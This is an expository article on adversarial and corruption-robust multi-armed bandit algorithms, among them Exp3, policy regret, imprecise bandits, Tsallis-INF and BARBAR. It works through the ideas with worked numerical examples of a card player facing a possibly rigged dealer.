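A player who can't verify results or probe the dealer can still limit what a rigged game costs her, as long as the money she sees herself win or lose is real. She doesn't need to know whether anyone is cheating. *Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995) studies a casino that can set every arm's reward in each round however it likes, knowing everything the player has done so far. It describes a method, Exp3, that earns nearly as much on average as the best single arm, whatever the casino does. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) simplifies the method and proves a stronger guarantee.

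### How Exp3 works

The name is short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". The learner gives each of the K arms a weight, initially 1, and chooses a number γ between 0 and 1 that controls how much it explores. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner turns the weights into probabilities. Arm i gets p(i) = (1 − γ) · w(i)/W + γ/K, where w(i) is its weight and W is the sum of all the weights.
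2. It picks an arm at random with these probabilities and plays it.
3. It divides the reward it receives by the probability of the arm it played. This is its estimate of that arm's reward. Its estimate for every other arm is 0.
4. It multiplies each arm's weight by exp(γ/K × estimated reward).

Suppose the card player uses Exp3 with γ = 0.2 to choose between bold and cautious play. She happens to play boldly in the first round and cautiously in the second, and wins both.

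| | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: weight | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Estimated reward after a bold win | 1/0.5 = 2 | 0 |
| Round 2: weight | exp(0.1 × 2) = 1.221 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.540 | 0.460 |
| Estimated reward after a cautious win | 0 | 1/0.46 = 2.173 |
| Round 3: weight | 1.221 | exp(0.1 × 2.173) = 1.243 |
| Probability | 0.497 | 0.503 |

Each way of playing has now won its only attempt, but cautious play is slightly ahead because she was less likely to try it when it won. If she had lost the second hand, every estimate would have been 0 and the weights would have stayed the same.

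Dividing by the probability makes each estimate correct on average, even though she sees only one result per round. Before the second hand, the estimate for cautious play had a 46% chance of being 2.173 and a 54% chance of being 0. The average is 1, the reward the dealer had assigned to cautious play. This works for any rewards the dealer assigns, so she doesn't need to assume anything about how he chooses the rewards.

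The γ/K term in the first step ensures that she never stops trying any arm. Otherwise, she might give up on an arm that did badly early on and miss it when it improved. The term also limits how large an estimate can get, since a reward of 1 on an arm chosen with tiny probability would produce a huge one.

### Why the choice must be random

The upper-confidence-bound rule involves no randomness, so a dealer who knows the learner is using it can predict each choice and make that arm lose while all the others win. With ten arms, the learner earns nothing while nine arms win in every round. At least one arm therefore wins at least 90% of the time, so the learner's regret over 100,000 rounds is at least 90,000.

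A dealer who knows that the learner uses Exp3 can calculate the probability of each arm but can't predict which one the learner will draw. If he makes the most likely arm lose and the others win, the learner will sometimes play one of the others and increase that arm's weight.

### How strong the guarantee is

The proof follows W, the sum of the weights. W can grow quickly only if the learner earns a lot. But W is also at least as large as the weight of any single arm, which grows exponentially with that arm's estimated total reward. No arm can therefore get far ahead of the learner's own earnings. If G is the total reward of the best arm, this gives

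expected regret ≤ (e − 1) · γ · G + (K ln K)/γ.

A larger γ increases the first term, which includes the regret from exploring, and decreases the second, which reflects how slowly the weights respond to good results. Since G is at most T, we can replace G with T in the bound. The γ that minimizes the sum then makes the two terms equal, and the expected regret is at most 2.63 √(TK ln K).

With 10 arms and 100,000 rounds, this bound is about 4,000, or 0.04 per round. The learner explores at random in only about 1.2% of the rounds. With a million rounds, the bound is about 12,600, or 0.013 per round. The 1995 version's bound, of order T^(2/3), is about 14,600 for 10 arms and 100,000 rounds.

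No method can do much better in the worst case. Auer and colleagues prove that for any learner and any number of rounds, there is an honest game with fixed odds in which regret is at least of order √(KT). One arm in such a game can be better than the rest by about √(K/T), which is too little to find reliably in T rounds. A learner that misses it loses that much in most rounds, or about √(KT) in total. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives a version of this lower bound that equals √(KT)/20 for rewards between 0 and 1. For 10 arms and 100,000 rounds that is only 50, so the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate but are far apart. Other methods remove the ln K factor from the upper bound.

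Even in honest games, the worst-case regret over T rounds with K arms is of order √(KT), so rigging the game can't make the worst case much worse. A learner that uses Exp3 gives up speed in easy honest games. If one of two arms has an average reward 0.2 higher than the other, the upper-confidence-bound rule has a regret of at most about 550 over a million rounds, while the bound for Exp3 is about 3,100. Some algorithms come close to the upper-confidence-bound rule's rate in honest games and to Exp3's rate in rigged ones.

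The guarantee is also weak for short games. If bold play wins 48% of hands and cautious play 44%, a player who tosses a coin each time averages 0.02 fewer wins per hand than one who always plays boldly. Exp3's bound for two arms doesn't guarantee a smaller loss than that until about 24,000 hands. A player using Exp3 may do better than the bound before then, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Auer and colleagues show that the result still holds if the dealer can end the game whenever he likes, because ending it is equivalent to paying nothing from then on. The bound depends on G, not T, so it is smaller when the best arm rarely pays. If the best of ten arms pays only 1,000 times, the bound is about 400. A version of Exp3 achieves this rate without knowing G beforehand by guessing it and restarting with a higher guess when necessary. These bounds apply to regret averaged over the learner's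 random choices, but a more complex version keeps regret to order √(KT ln(KT/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

A learner can also be compared with strategies instead of a single arm. If N strategies each recommend how to play, such as "play boldly when the deck is new", the learner can keep its regret against the best of them to order √(TK ln N). Going from 10 strategies to 1,000 raises this bound by a factor of only 1.7. In other versions, the comparison is with sequences of arms that switch a limited number of times.

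### Low regret in a losing game

If the dealer wins every hand whichever arm the player chooses, Exp3 has no regret, because no single arm would have done better, but the player still loses all her bets. She can limit her losses by making "sit out this hand" one of the arms.

Suppose she bets one stake per hand at even money and chooses among bold play, cautious play and sitting out. Her reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for sitting out. The range of rewards is twice as wide as before, which doubles the bound to about 950 stakes over 10,000 hands. Sitting out every hand would have earned 0, so she loses at most about 950 stakes on average, whatever the dealer does. If she could not sit out, he could win 10,000 stakes from her.

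With Exp3, she would also sit out most hands in an honest game with a large enough house edge. But she would keep playing nearly one hand in a hundred, because Exp3 keeps exploring in case the game improves. A player who is sure the game won't improve would do better to leave.

The guarantee applies to the rewards that Exp3 receives, so it offers no protection against a screen that reverses every result.

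### A dealer who waits for a large bet

The bound on Exp3's regret still holds if the dealer reacts to how the player bets, but low regret may then not mean that the player did well. In 1995, Auer and colleagues themselves called the definition of regret "a bit strange" for this case.

Suppose a dealer lets the player win an average of 20 cents per hand on small bets until she makes her first large bet. From then on, she loses an average of 20 cents on small bets and much more on large ones. A learner that explores will soon try a large bet. If it then goes back to small bets, it loses about $2,000 over 10,000 hands. Its regret is almost zero, because small bets were the best choice on the hands that followed. But a player who never made a large bet would have won about $2,000.

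Avoiding large bets isn't safe either. A second dealer might also pay an average of 20 cents on small bets at first, but reward her first large bet by paying 60 cents on every later hand. She can't tell the two dealers apart until she makes a large bet. If she makes one immediately, she earns 40 cents less per hand than she could have with the first dealer, and if she never does, she falls equally short with the second. Whatever she does, she falls short by an average of at least 20 cents per hand with one of them.

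### Policy regret

Policy regret, the measure that Arora and colleagues introduced, captures such losses. Let f_t(a₁, …, a_t) be the learner's loss in round t, which may depend on every action so far. Policy regret against the best single arm is

E[Σ f_t(a₁, …, a_t)] − min over a of Σ f_t(a, …, a).

In the second term, the dealer reacts to a player who always uses arm a. Ordinary regret instead uses f_t(a₁, …, a_{t−1}, a) for that term, so the dealer still reacts to the learner's earlier choices.

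Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can reduce its ordinary regret by making the alternatives look bad. Suppose that whenever the learner takes a certain action, the dealer makes every arm lose the next round. If the learner keeps taking that action, it loses almost every round, but so does every arm it is compared with. Its regret therefore stops growing, even though it has learned nothing about how to win.

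No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. With two arms, any learner must have at least a 50% chance of starting with one of them, and the adversary can work out which one from the learner's program. If the learner starts with that arm, the adversary makes it lose every later round. Otherwise, the adversary lets it win every round. On average, the learner loses about half the rounds or more, while a player who always used the other arm would lose none. Yet the learner's ordinary regret is zero, because after the first round both arms always give the same result.

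A dealer can also target Exp3 itself by copying its calculations and setting the loss on each arm equal to the probability that Exp3 will play it. Exp3 then ends up playing all the arms about equally often and loses at a constant rate, while a player who stuck to a single arm would lose less and less per round.

### Dealers who forget

These dealers hold a grudge forever. The learner can do better if the dealer's choices depend only on its last m actions and the current one. For example, suppose a dealer remembers only the previous hand, and the player's chances of winning are as follows:

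| Previous hand | Chance of winning with cautious play | Chance of winning with bold play |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% | 70% |
| Bold | 20% | 30% |

Bold play always raises the chance of winning the current hand by 10 percentage points, so a player with low ordinary regret must play boldly nearly all the time. She then wins about 30% of hands, though she would win 60% if she always played cautiously. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) considers whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret. It doesn't in this game, because a player who is cautious on nearly every hand has almost no policy regret, but her ordinary regret grows by 0.1 per hand.

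Arora and colleagues solve this problem by dividing the game into blocks. The learner plays the same arm throughout a block and then gives Exp3 the average result as if it came from a single round. After the first m rounds of a block, the dealer remembers only the current arm, so the average mostly reflects what the arm earns when played steadily. If Exp3's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), then with blocks of τ rounds, where τ is greater than m, its policy regret is at most

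τ · R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

The middle term covers the first m rounds of each block, when the dealer may still be reacting to the previous arm. Longer blocks reduce this term but give Exp3 fewer results to learn from. Blocks of order T^(1/3) rounds give the best tradeoff, with policy regret of order T^(2/3).

Against the dealer in the table, blocks of 22 hands keep the player's policy regret below about 9,200 over 100,000 hands. She therefore wins at least 50% of hands on average, compared with about 30% if she uses Exp3 without blocks. She doesn't need to know m to get a sublinear bound. If she knows it, she can leave the first m hands of each block out of the average, which makes the bound grow more slowly with m.

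The same method limits the loss from switching arms. If each switch adds a fixed penalty, the learner's loss in a round depends only on its current and previous arms, as it does against an adversary with a memory of one round. Because the learner keeps the same arm throughout each block of τ rounds, it switches at most T/τ times, and its regret including the penalties is again of order T^(2/3).

Arora and colleagues left open whether a better method existed. In 2014, Ofer Dekel and three co-authors proved that with bandit feedback and a fixed penalty for each switch, no method can improve on T^(2/3) regret by more than logarithmic factors. In their construction, the losses on the arms drift up and down together, so the learner can't compare a recent result on one arm with an old result on another and has to keep switching to find out which is better.

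### What the rules of the game guarantee

Ordinary regret has a clear meaning against an opponent who reacts if fixed rules determine each hand's payoff. Suppose the dealer secretly chooses a red or a blue deck before each hand. Bold play wins 60% of the time against the red deck and 30% against the blue one. Cautious play wins 40% against red and 50% against blue. If the player plays boldly on a random quarter of the hands and cautiously on the rest, she wins 45% of the time against either deck, which is the most she can guarantee and is called the value of the game.

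Auer and colleagues show that Exp3 approaches this value even if she doesn't know any of these percentages. Whatever decks the dealer used, the random mixture would have won 45% of those hands on average, so at least one of the two ways of playing would have won 45% or more. Over 100,000 hands, Exp3's regret relative to the better of them is at most about 980, so she wins at least 44% of hands on average. This holds even if the dealer reacts to her play, because he still has to choose one of the two decks.

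### Imprecise bandits

Kosoy's imprecise bandits extend this idea to environments between stochastic and adversarial. Each arm has a fixed set of distributions instead of a single one, and each time the learner plays an arm, nature may choose any distribution from that arm's set. The choice can depend on everything that has happened, including the learner's current action. The learner doesn't know the sets, only a class of hypotheses about them that includes the true one.

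Each set is a credal set, meaning that it is closed and contains every mixture of its members. Economists and philosophers use such sets to describe uncertainty that a single probability can't express. Kosoy gives the example of an urn with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually pay less to bet on either color from this urn than from one they know is half red and half black. This makes sense if they judge each bet by the worst proportion they consider possible.

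Kosoy measures regret in a similar way. The guaranteed value v(a) of an arm is its expected reward under the worst distribution in its set. If V is the highest of these values, then

regret = T · V − expected earnings.

Suppose the dealer in the two-deck game hears the player's call before he chooses a deck. Bold play then guarantees her a 30% chance of winning and cautious play 40%, so V is 40%. If he uses only the red deck, bold play wins 60% of the time, but her regret is still measured against 40%. She can still benefit when nature is less hostile than the worst case. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) notes that low regret under every hypothesis guarantees her nearly the highest V of any hypothesis consistent with nature's behavior. If one of her hypotheses is that bold play always has at least a 55% chance of winning, and it is true, she is guaranteed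 nearly 55%.

With few arms, Exp3 already achieves low regret by this standard, because the best arm earns at least V per round on average. But its regret bound grows with the number of arms. With 10,000 arms and 100,000 rounds, the bound exceeds 100,000, so it guarantees nothing.

One of Kosoy's examples has infinitely many arms. A city decides how long to keep the traffic lights green on the roads to the beach and the cinema. Residents make an unknown but constant average number of leisure trips, and the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and even the lights. A slight change in the lights could change the traffic abruptly, so results from one setting may not apply to similar ones. The city can still learn the average total and find a setting that works reasonably well for any split.

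Kosoy's algorithm adapts the optimism of the upper-confidence-bound rule. It chooses the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed value among those it hasn't ruled out, and plays that hypothesis's best arm. It keeps playing this arm until the average outcome rules out a substantial part of the remaining set, then chooses again. A false hypothesis can survive for a long time if the arm keeps earning the guaranteed value, but then the learner loses nothing by believing it.

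For classes with a suitable linear structure, regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound depends on the dimension and geometry of the class but not on the number of arms. Regret grows only as log T if the hypotheses are far enough apart. One sufficient condition is that, under every hypothesis, the best arm's guaranteed value exceeds the best-case value of any poorer arm by a fixed margin.

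The linear structure is a substantial restriction because hypotheses must be equations, such as "the average number of trips is 10,000", and not inequalities, such as "it is at least 10,000". For one family of hypotheses that approach inequalities, Kosoy proves that regret can be of order T^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension of the arms. This is T^0.8 when D is 11 and close to linear when D is large. Kosoy also reports, without proof, that regret bounds are often poor when the learner sees only its reward and the hypotheses are inequalities about that reward. The algorithm therefore usually relies on richer feedback, such as the number of trips on each road.

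### Extensions and computing limits

Appel and Kosoy extend the model to games with several steps per round, in which each action affects the situation the learner faces next. For some families of these games, regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with the number of steps. Their method's regret against the guaranteed value, however, is of order √T over T rounds, where the best earlier bound was of order T^(2/3). They also improve the bound for Kosoy's linear bandits, making it proportional to the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of the square of that dimension.

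Their method makes forecasts by simulating a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market's forecast whenever the two conflict. The method sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The forecast can't keep conflicting with a true hypothesis, because that hypothesis's bettor would eventually own more money than the whole market contains. Another bettor, a pessimist, profits whenever the forecast overestimates the reward, which keeps the learner from overestimating it for long.

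None of these results showed that a computer could carry out the calculations in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe the first special case with a fast algorithm in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* ("robust bandits" is a newer name for imprecise bandits). The arms and the outcomes must each fill a ball, such as a disk or a solid sphere, and the rewards and hypotheses must be linear. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak disclose that the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved their original regret bound from T^(2/3) to √T, and that AI models drafted the proofs in the appendix. The preprint appeared in October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

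Small changes to this special case make the problem NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast algorithm. This happens, for example, if the set of outcomes is a simplex, the shape that represents probabilities over a finite list of results, such as the cards in a deck. Finding the best arm is then hard even for a learner that already knows the true hypothesis. But a learner with a manageable number of arms can avoid the difficulty by using Exp3.

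## Learning when only some of the feedback is falsified

Exp3 protects the player against every dealer but learns slowly from an honest one. The upper-confidence-bound rule learns faster, but a dealer can steer it away from the best arm by falsifying very few hands. Several intermediate methods learn quickly from an honest dealer, and their losses grow only gradually with the amount of cheating.

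### How a few lies can mislead an efficient learner

Suppose bold play wins 50% of hands, cautious play wins 40%, and the player plays a million hands. An efficient learner tries the worse of two arms on the order of ln T/Δ² times, or about 1,400 times here. The upper limit for Slivkins's version of the upper-confidence-bound rule is eight times as high, but it grows in the same way. The learner therefore bases its estimate of the arm it rejects on about 0.14% of the hands, and a dealer who wants it to reject the better arm needs to lie on only some of those hands.

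Suppose the dealer sees how she plays each hand and then reports two in five of her bold wins as losses. Bold play now seems to win only 30% of hands, so she treats it as the worse option. She tries it about 1,400 times and plays nearly all her other hands cautiously. The dealer misreports only about 280 hands, but she wins about 100,000 fewer than she could have.

He needs even fewer lies if he reports every bold hand as a loss, which widens the apparent gap to 0.4. She then gives up on bold play after about 86 tries, and he has to lie only about 43 times. The number of lies grows with ln T, so a game of a billion hands requires only 50% more.

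In 2018, Kwang-Sung Jun and three co-authors described an attack of this kind on the upper-confidence-bound rule that an attacker can carry out without knowing the true odds. In 2019, Fang Liu and Ness Shroff described one that doesn't require knowing which algorithm the learner uses. Both attacks need falsification of order log T. Rangi and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, showing that an attacker who falsifies less than this order can't cause the upper-confidence-bound rule to have linear regret.

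The player can defend herself if she knows that the falsifications add up to at most C. The average of n reports can then be wrong by at most C/n, so she adds C/n to each arm's margin for uncertainty. This works even against a dealer who sees her choices. But if C is 280, she must try an arm 11,200 times before the extra margin falls to 0.025, and the wider margin slows her learning even when the dealer is honest.

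If she doesn't know C, a method in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* keeps her regret to order √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithmic factors. She can't also have logarithmic regret when the dealer is honest, because a dishonest dealer could then cause her very large regret with only order log T lies. She could instead pay for verified outcomes.

Much of the research on partial falsification assumes a weaker dealer, who must decide which results to falsify before he learns the player's choice. To falsify the results of bold play, he has to tamper with them even on the many hands she plays cautiously, where the tampering is wasted.

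### Testing for honesty while learning

Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, introduced an algorithm called SAO, for "stochastic and adversarial optimal". It starts by assuming that the odds are fixed and keeps checking this assumption. With two arms, a simplified version works as follows:

1. The learner explores by tossing a coin before each hand to decide which arm to play. It stops when one arm's estimated average is ahead by more than 24c/√t after t hands, where c is proportional to log T.
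2. If exploring took τ hands, the learner then mostly plays the leading arm. On hand t, it plays the other arm with probability τ/(2t).
3. After each of these later hands, it runs two consistency checks. If either fails, it switches for good to Exp3.P, the version of Exp3 whose regret bound holds with high probability.

If exploring took 10,000 hands, the learner still plays the trailing arm 5% of the time at hand 100,000 and 0.5% of the time at hand one million.

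The checks use two averages for each arm. The plain average is the arm's average reward over only the hands on which the learner played it. The weighted average estimates what the arm would have averaged if the learner had always played it. To compute it, the learner divides each reward from the arm by the probability of playing the arm on that hand, as Exp3 does, then divides the sum by the number of hands so far.

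One check compares the weighted averages of the two arms. The leading arm must still be ahead, by about one third to five thirds of the lead that ended exploration. A dealer who makes the trailing arm improve, or the leading arm look too good, will fail this check.

The other check compares each arm's plain average with its weighted average. Both estimate the same number if the odds are fixed, but they diverge if the odds change, because the plain average gives more weight to periods when the learner played the arm often. Suppose cautious play wins 40% of hands during 10,000 hands of exploration and 60% afterward, when the learner plays it less often. After 100,000 hands, its plain average will be about 54% and its weighted average about 58%.

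The checks must be strict enough that a dealer who passes them can't do much harm, but loose enough that an honest dealer nearly always passes. Bubeck and Slivkins found it surprising that checks can meet both requirements when the learner plays one arm so rarely. A false alarm is tolerable because Exp3.P also works in honest games, though more slowly.

Bubeck and Slivkins prove that, with K arms, SAO's regret in an honest game is of order (K/Δ) log² T · log K, where Δ is the smallest gap. Its expected regret against any adversary, including an adaptive one, is of order √(KT) times logarithmic factors.

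These guarantees are hard to use in games of realistic length. If c equals ln T, the simplified version needs about 11 million hands to recognize a gap of 0.1. In a million-hand game, the player would toss a coin on every hand and win about 50,000 fewer hands than by always playing boldly. Bubeck and Slivkins describe their solution as a theoretical proof of concept.

### What better tests can and cannot achieve

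In an honest game, SAO's regret grows as log² T, while the best possible rate is log T. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (Auer and Chiang, 2016) presents SAPO, which reaches the better rate. To do this, SAPO can play a dropped arm only on the order of log T times in the whole game, which leaves very little data for testing.

SAPO therefore runs many weak tests, each checking whether a dropped arm has recently given higher rewards than expected from its earlier record. A single test may give a false alarm up to 21% of the time and miss a real improvement up to 4% of the time. It switches to Exp3.P only after a number of alarms proportional to log T, which reduces the risk of rejecting an honest dealer to the order of 1/T.

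Each test covers twice as many hands as the previous one if that test gave no alarm, and half as many if it did. Long tests can make SAPO slow to notice when a dropped arm improves, but its earlier gains offset the resulting loss. While the arm was doing badly, SAPO was earning more than a player who always used that arm.

SAPO keeps its pseudo-regret, measured against the arm that is best in expectation, to order log T in honest games and order √(T log T) in adversarial ones. Auer and Chiang also prove that no algorithm can match both bounds in expected regret, which is measured against the arm that turned out best in each game. If a learner's regret in honest games grows more slowly than log² T, some adaptive adversary can push its expected regret far above √T.

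The argument uses two arms. The first always pays 1/2, and the second wins with probability 3/8. The game is split into phases, each three times as long as the one before, so the number of phases grows with log T. A learner with regret of order log T plays the second arm only about log T times, so in at least one phase it plays that arm just a few times on average. The dealer can identify this phase from the learner's program. When it begins, he raises the second arm's chance of winning to 5/8.

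A few plays can easily look normal despite the change, so the learner has a fair chance of missing it for the whole phase. All the earlier phases together are at most half as long as this one, so the second arm overtakes the first, and the learner ends the phase well behind the second arm. By making the first phase long enough, the dealer can make this gap grow almost in proportion to T.

A learner that notices the change does better than it would have by playing either arm all evening, because it used each arm while that arm was the better one. Its regret that evening is negative. In pseudo-regret, these good evenings offset the bad ones, which is why the result doesn't apply to SAPO. An adaptive dealer can prevent the good evenings by lowering the second arm's odds again as soon as the learner starts to explore it more. The first arm is then the better one over the whole evening, and the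 learner's regret is close to zero instead of negative.

### A method that needs no test

Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin showed that a learner can do well with both kinds of dealer without ever testing for honesty. Their algorithm, Tsallis-INF, estimates each arm's total loss much as Exp3 estimates rewards. It differs in how it turns these totals into probabilities. If L(i) is the estimated total loss of arm i after t hands, the learner plays arm i with probability

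p(i) = 4 / [η · (L(i) − x)]², with η = 2/√t,

where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose one arm loses Δ more per hand than the best arm. After t hands its total loss is about Δt higher, so the learner plays it with probability roughly 4/[(2/√t) · Δt]², which equals 1/(Δ²t). With a gap of 0.1, the learner plays the worse arm on about one hand in 100 around hand 10,000, and one in 10,000 around hand one million. Summing 1/(Δ²t) over all T hands gives about (ln T)/Δ² plays of the worse arm, the same order as for the upper-confidence-bound rule. If the arm starts doing better, its deficit shrinks and the learner plays it more often, without needing an alarm.

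The proof combines two facts about the pseudo-regret R. Suppose there are two arms, and let S be the expected number of times the learner plays the worse one. R is at most of order √(S ln T), whatever the rewards are. In an honest game, R also equals ΔS, where Δ is the gap between the arms' mean rewards. Together, these imply that S is at most of order ln T/Δ², so R is at most of order ln T/Δ.

If the dealer alters the rewards by a total of C, the second relation weakens to R ≥ ΔS − C. Combining it with the first now gives

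R of order ln T/Δ + √(C · ln T/Δ).

With a gap of 0.1 and a million hands, the first term is about 140. If the dealer alters 1,000 hands, the sum rises to about 510, ignoring constant factors. If the dealer controls every hand, the regret is still at most of order √(KT), without the ln K factor in Exp3's bound.

### Layers of increasing caution

Lykouris and colleagues build their method from several copies of a simple algorithm. Each copy plays its remaining arms in rotation and permanently drops an arm once the evidence shows that another is better. On the order of log T falsified results early on can make a single copy drop bold play permanently.

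Suppose first that the player knows C. She runs a slow copy on a random fraction 1/C of the hands and a fast copy on the rest. The dealer doesn't know which copy will play the next hand, so on average about one of his C alterations falls on a hand the slow copy plays. The slow copy is therefore more reliable, and when it drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too.

If she doesn't know C, she runs about log₂ T copies, or 20 for a million hands. Copy ℓ plays about 2^(−ℓ) of the hands, so the tenth plays roughly one in a thousand. If the dealer alters 1,000 hands, the tenth copy plays about one of them. The faster copies may choose wrongly, but only until the tenth has enough data to overrule them.

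That can take a long time. If the tenth copy needs about 1,400 plays of an arm, the whole game must last at least 1.4 million hands. The regret bound reflects this, because it multiplies KC by 1/Δ for each poorer arm and by further logarithmic factors. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and 1,000 altered hands, KC/Δ is 20,000, and the logarithmic factors raise the bound above the 100,000 wins that could be lost in a million-hand game.

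### Giving poor arms another chance

Gupta and colleagues avoid multiplying C by 1/Δ with an algorithm called BARBAR ("Bad Arms get Recourse"), which never drops an arm. It divides the game into epochs, each typically about four times as long as the last. In each epoch, the learner plays every arm a number of times proportional to 1/Δ̂², up to a cap that rises with each epoch. Here Δ̂ is the arm's gap as estimated in the previous epoch.

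Because the estimates use results only from the previous epoch, the dealer's lies soon lose most of their effect. Suppose the true gap is 0.1 and he wants bold play to look no better than cautious play during an epoch of N hands. He must turn a bold win into a loss on a tenth of the hands, including those she plays cautiously. In the next epoch, she plays each arm about 4N times and loses about 0.4N wins by playing cautiously so often, or about four wins for each hand he altered. If he then stops, her estimates will be accurate again for the following epoch.

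The same falsified results do more harm when there are more arms. By lowering only the best arm's results, the dealer can make it look like all the others, and the learner then wastes about 4N plays on each poorer arm. This is why BARBAR's regret bound contains KC instead of C. The rest of the bound is the sum of 1/Δ over the poorer arms, times logarithmic factors. BARBAT, a 2025 revision of the algorithm, removes the factor K from the corruption term, up to logarithmic factors.

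### Why some bounds grow with C and others with its square root

These bounds appear inconsistent because they use different definitions of regret. In the table, D is the sum of 1/Δ over the poorer arms. In every row, the dealer may react to earlier hands but must commit before he knows the learner's current choice.

| Method | Regret, ignoring logarithms | Rewards counted | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
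| Layers (Lykouris and colleagues) | D + KCD | altered | with high probability |
| BARBAR (Gupta and colleagues) | D + KC | true | with high probability |
| Tsallis-INF (Zimmert and Seldin) | D + √(CD) | altered | on average |

Suppose there are four ways of playing. The best wins 50% of hands and the other three win 40%. During the first 10,000 hands, the dealer turns the best one's win into a loss on 8% of hands, or 800 in all. This lowers its win rate to 42%, and a lead of two percentage points is hard to detect when 10,000 hands are split among four ways of playing.

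If the altered results are her real wins and losses, playing a poorer way on all 10,000 hands gives her only 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 fewer wins on average than playing the best way. If only the reports are false, the best way still wins 50% of hands, and the same choices give her 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 fewer wins on average.

Ito's *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) uses this strategy to prove a lower bound. With a budget of C, the dealer can reduce the gap to about √(ΔK/C) for C/Δ hands. Any learner's regret in the altered rewards can then be of order √(CK/Δ), so Tsallis-INF's dependence on C is the best possible up to a logarithmic factor. Its regret in true rewards over the same hands can be of order C.

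Ito also explains how to convert a bound in altered rewards into one in true rewards. The two kinds of regret differ by at most 2C, and √(CD) is never more than the average of C and D, so Tsallis-INF's square-root bound implies a bound of order C + D in true rewards, again ignoring logarithms. This bound grows linearly with C, as it must, but without BARBAR's factor K. However, a bound of order C in true rewards doesn't imply a square-root bound in altered ones.

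The last column of the table also explains the apparent conflict between a linear bound and the square-root bound of Tsallis-INF. Lykouris and colleagues prove that a learner with regret of order log T in honest games can have regret of order C even when only the altered rewards count. In their proof, which adapts an argument of Auer and Chiang, the dealer makes the best arm look poor until a period when the learner will hardly try it, then stops altering the rewards. The probability that the learner misses the change doesn't shrink as the game gets longer. The Tsallis-INF bound is consistent with this result because it limits average regret, and evenings with negative regret offset the bad ones. A player who has only one evening may care more about the linear bound.

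### Naming the best arm

A learner using Tsallis-INF can earn at nearly the best rate, on average, in both honest and rigged games. But when the task is to name the best arm, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) prove in *Best of both worlds* that no learner can always achieve the best error rate in both. They first presented this work at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2018, and the 2026 version adds computer-checked proofs of the main results.

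The learner plays n rounds and then names the arm it thinks is best. The rewards it collects along the way don't matter. In an honest environment, the best arm is the one with the highest mean reward. In a rigged one, an adversary fixes all the rewards in advance, and the best arm is the one with the highest total reward over the n rounds.

Against such a dealer, the learner can hardly do better than to pick an arm at random for every hand. In an honest game, it can do better by concentrating on the arms that are hard to tell apart. Let Δ_k be the gap of the k-th best arm, so that Δ₂ is the smallest gap. The probability of error shrinks roughly as exp(−n/H), where H measures how hard the problem is:

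- H = max k/Δ_k² for the best methods that assume an honest game.
- H = max k/(Δ₂Δ_k) at best for a learner that must also cope with a dishonest dealer.
- H = K/Δ₂² for a learner that always plays at random.

Each maximum is over k from 2 to K. If a learner's error in honest games is much smaller than the second line allows, then for any sufficiently large number of hands, a dealer could fix rewards in advance that make the learner name the wrong arm with probability at least 1/16.

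The proof uses an arm that the learner seldom tries early on. Consider two games, one honest and one rigged, in which the first arm wins 50% of hands throughout. In the honest game, the second arm wins 50.5% throughout, so it is the best arm. In the rigged game, the second arm wins only 40% during the first two fifths of the game and 50.5% after that. Its overall average is about 46%, so the first arm is best. The games differ only in the second arm's early results, so a learner that hardly tried that arm early on can't tell them apart, but it has to name a different arm as best in each.

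With only two arms, the three values of H are equal, so the card player can choose between bold and cautious play at random and lose little by preparing for a dishonest dealer. With many arms, this preparation can require many more hands. Suppose there are 200 arms, and the gaps grow with the square root of the rank, as Δ_k = Δ₂√(k/2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner that must cope with both kinds of dealer needs about 10 times as many hands as one that assumes honesty, and a learner that always plays at random needs about 100 times as many.

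Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give a simple algorithm, P1, that comes within logarithmic factors of the limit. Before each hand, it ranks the arms by their estimated totals and plays the one in k-th place with probability proportional to 1/k. With 200 arms, it plays the current leader on 17% of hands and the arm in last place on 0.085%, about a sixth as often as random play would. Every arm therefore still has a reasonable chance of being played, which limits how much a dealer can hide. In honest games, most of P1's advantage comes from playing the leading arms more often.

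## Learning when the environment changes over time

Exp3 and Tsallis-INF earn nearly as much as the best single way of playing, but that is a low standard if the odds change. Suppose bold play wins 60% of hands before midnight and 40% afterward, while cautious play does the reverse. If the card player plays equally many hands before and after midnight, she wins 50% by sticking to either way of playing, but 60% by switching from bold to cautious play at midnight. To come close to 60%, she has to notice the change, or at least stop relying on results from before it.

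### Why a change can go unnoticed

If bold play wins 50% of hands and cautious play wins 40%, an efficient learner soon plays boldly on nearly every hand. If cautious play then starts winning 60%, the results of her bold hands stay the same, so she can discover the change only by trying cautious play again. As long as nothing has changed, each try lowers her expected number of wins by 0.1.

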